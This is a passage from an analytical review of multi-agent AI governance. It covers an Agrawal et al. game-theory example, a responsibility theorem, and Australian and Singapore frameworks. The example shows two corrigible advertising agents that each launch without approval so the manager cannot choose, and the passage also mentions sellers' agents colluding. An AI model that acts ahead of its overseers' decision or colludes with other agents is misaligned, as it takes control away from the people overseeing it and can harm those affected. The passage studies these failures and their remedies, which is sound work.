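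In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can approve or stop both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the firm gets 40 per cent of what the first would have earned alone plus 60 per cent of what the second would have earned alone. Both agents want the firm to do well, but each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. Both also know that the manager sometimes makes mistakes.

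If the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting, worth 0.49, to launching, worth 0.48. The table shows each agent's expected value when both are running. It omits switching off, which is never the best choice here.

| | Second agent waits | Second agent launches |
|---|---|---|
| First agent waits | 0.39, 0.40 | −0.18, 0.39 |
| First agent launches | 0.41, 0.03 | −0.10, 0.10 |

If both agents are waiting, the first can gain 0.02 by launching instead. The second then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The only equilibrium is for both to launch. Each agent launches because the manager might run only the other campaign if it waits. Both agents rate this result below waiting together, and the manager doesn't get to decide.

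These agents were only just corrigible to begin with, since each preferred waiting by 0.01. In the paper's model, an agent on its own waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where μ is the average value it expects from acting, σ is its uncertainty about that value, and β measures how error-prone the human is. Here σ and β are both 1, so the limit is 0.5, and 0.48 is close to it. Agrawal and colleagues report finding the same failure with many other ways of combining the agents' payoffs.

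The failure cannot occur if payoffs are additive, meaning that running both campaigns earns exactly the sum of what each earns alone. Each campaign then adds the same amount whatever the other agent does, so neither agent's choice affects the other's. Individually corrigible agents therefore always form a corrigible group. But a small departure from additivity can break this. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from launching alone, and running both campaigns earns a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent launches, launching as well adds 0.55, which is over the limit, so the agent stops waiting.

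A manager who never made mistakes would also prevent the failure, because giving her more options could not make the result worse. Agrawal and colleagues state this for agents that are also certain of every payoff, but the argument holds without that certainty.

A more practical remedy is to remove the agents' ability to launch campaigns without approval, which the example assumes they have. If only the manager had the password to the advertising account, the agents' best remaining option would be to wait. But she would then have to approve every launch herself, which is easy for two campaigns but impossible for thousands an hour.

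Communication might help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used a different example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyberthreat. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act without waiting. Both outcomes are equilibria, so a system would wait if it were sure the other would too. In the advertising example, the first agent would launch even with that assurance.

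*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds that agents in multi-agent settings typically defer to a human more readily when they are less sure which game they are playing, but never defer to a human they expect to always choose the worse option.

### Identity, reputation and liability

Institutions usually act after harm has occurred, sometimes years later, so they protect people mainly by making agents' principals more careful beforehand. This works only if someone can find out who was responsible and penalize them.

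Agents and their principals can escape a bad reputation by changing names. If a buying agent gains 400 dollars by cheating a mill and a new account costs 5 dollars, concern for its reputation will not deter it. The marketplace could require a deposit of 500 dollars for each account and keep the money if the agent cheats. To do this, it would need to recognise cheating, but not to understand the agent. Liability can also discourage a principal from monitoring its agents, because a company that never checks what they do can more easily claim ignorance.

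In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue that for some groups of people and agents, no acceptable way of assigning responsibility exists. They set four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share of responsibility is greater than the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they themselves did.
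- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant's share is above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100 per cent.

The theorem concerns feedback loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another. For each AI agent in such a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers, which are how often it acts outside what a human would approve and how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest product for any of these agents, and k the number of participants in the smallest loop. The four conditions cannot all hold if

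Λ > 1 − 1/k

Tibebu and Shemtaga begin their proof by arguing that nobody in the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. Suppose a loop contains one person and two agents, and Λ is 0.7. Each participant can then bear at most 30 per cent of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 90 per cent, and nobody outside the loop can bear the remaining 10 per cent, because outsiders have no effect on the outcome in this model. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

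Foreseeability is the least reasonable of the conditions. It makes sense to blame people only for risks they could have foreseen, but a small risk does not imply a small share of the blame. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone, and does. Under this rule, the driver bears at most 1 per cent of the responsibility and nobody bears the rest. Courts have little trouble with such a case, which involves no AI or feedback loop.

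The driver is also a problem for the paper's other main claim, that an acceptable division of responsibility always exists below the threshold. The argument for that claim assumes that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1, but the driver's add up to less than 1.

The model applies attributability in a way that excludes too many people, though the principle itself sounds fair. A developer that trained the agents, or a company that switched them on, may take no part in the loop and still have a large effect on its outcome. A victim would normally sue these parties. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility no longer holds if a group as a whole can satisfy attributability. Courts already do something similar with *joint and several liability*, under which a victim can recover the full loss from any one of several wrongdoers.

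The threshold is also 0.5 for a loop of two participants and 0.9 for a loop of ten, so adding people to the smallest loop makes responsibility easier to assign. In practice, responsibility for harm is usually harder to assign when many people are involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga's tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems agreed with the theorem, but they acknowledge that the tests check only its internal consistency.

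The theorem is therefore weak evidence that courts will be unable to deal with AI agents. But it does give a reason to watch feedback loops, where each participant can become less able to foresee the result. A company can avoid some of these loops by having people review agents' work without letting the agents adjust to the reviewers' reactions in the same round.

### Proposals from Australia and Singapore

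*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share.

| Tier | Who governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | A bakery's ordering and accounting agents |
| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | Buyers' and mills' agents in one marketplace |
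| Open | Nobody governs the whole | A buying agent that answers strangers on the internet |

An owner has less control in each successive tier. In the first, she can switch off everything. In the second, she can switch off her own agent and complain to the marketplace about others. In the third, she depends on public infrastructure and collective action. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk and which risks no existing body can deal with, but they make no policy recommendations.

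The other document came out of a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It lists research priorities and ten principles for managing agents, several of which correspond to controls the bakery could use now. *Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access it needs, such as an account with a fixed sum in it. *Traceable identity* and *auditability* mean people can find out whose agent acted and what it did, and *interruptibility* means someone can stop it. The other six principles are validated deployment, resilience to attack, multi-agent stability, checks while the agent runs, legibility and human oversight.

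The Singapore principles mostly describe a well-run deployment, while the Australian tiers are more useful for working out who can bring one about. An owner could meet nearly all ten principles and still lose money to a badly designed marketplace. The contributors in Singapore recognise this gap, describing practices for multi-agent systems as less mature than most others and concluding that no single actor can make agents safe. They also added a research area on helping society withstand failures, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

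### Better agents or better rules

People who want to improve the agents can argue that rules are slow and incomplete. An agent's own restraint works when the agent makes a decision, including in situations that no rule covers and on the open internet, where nobody can enforce rules. Anthropic's experiments give this view some support. The choice of model made a large difference in both the conflict over rewriting one program and the fantasy-game project, while organising the game's builders into teams made little difference.

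One argument for better rules is that good agents can still produce bad outcomes under bad rules. The bakeries' agents and the advertising agents did nothing wrong by their own standards. A principal also cannot choose which agents hers will meet. Changing the setting can have a large effect on how the same model behaves. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion nearly disappeared when they increased the number of patient sellers from three to five.

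Sourbut and colleagues' results support both improving agents and setting shared rules. Principals can lose out because their agents serve them badly or cooperate badly, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. Which approach matters more depends largely on who controls the agents. A company that runs all of them can choose a better model, limit its access and switch everything off, so improving the agents helps a lot. When the agents belong to competitors, each owner can improve only her own, and shared rules matter more. But those rules work only if the agents follow them or someone can detect violations and act on them in time. On the open internet, often neither condition is met, and an owner's most reliable option may be to limit what her own agent can do there.
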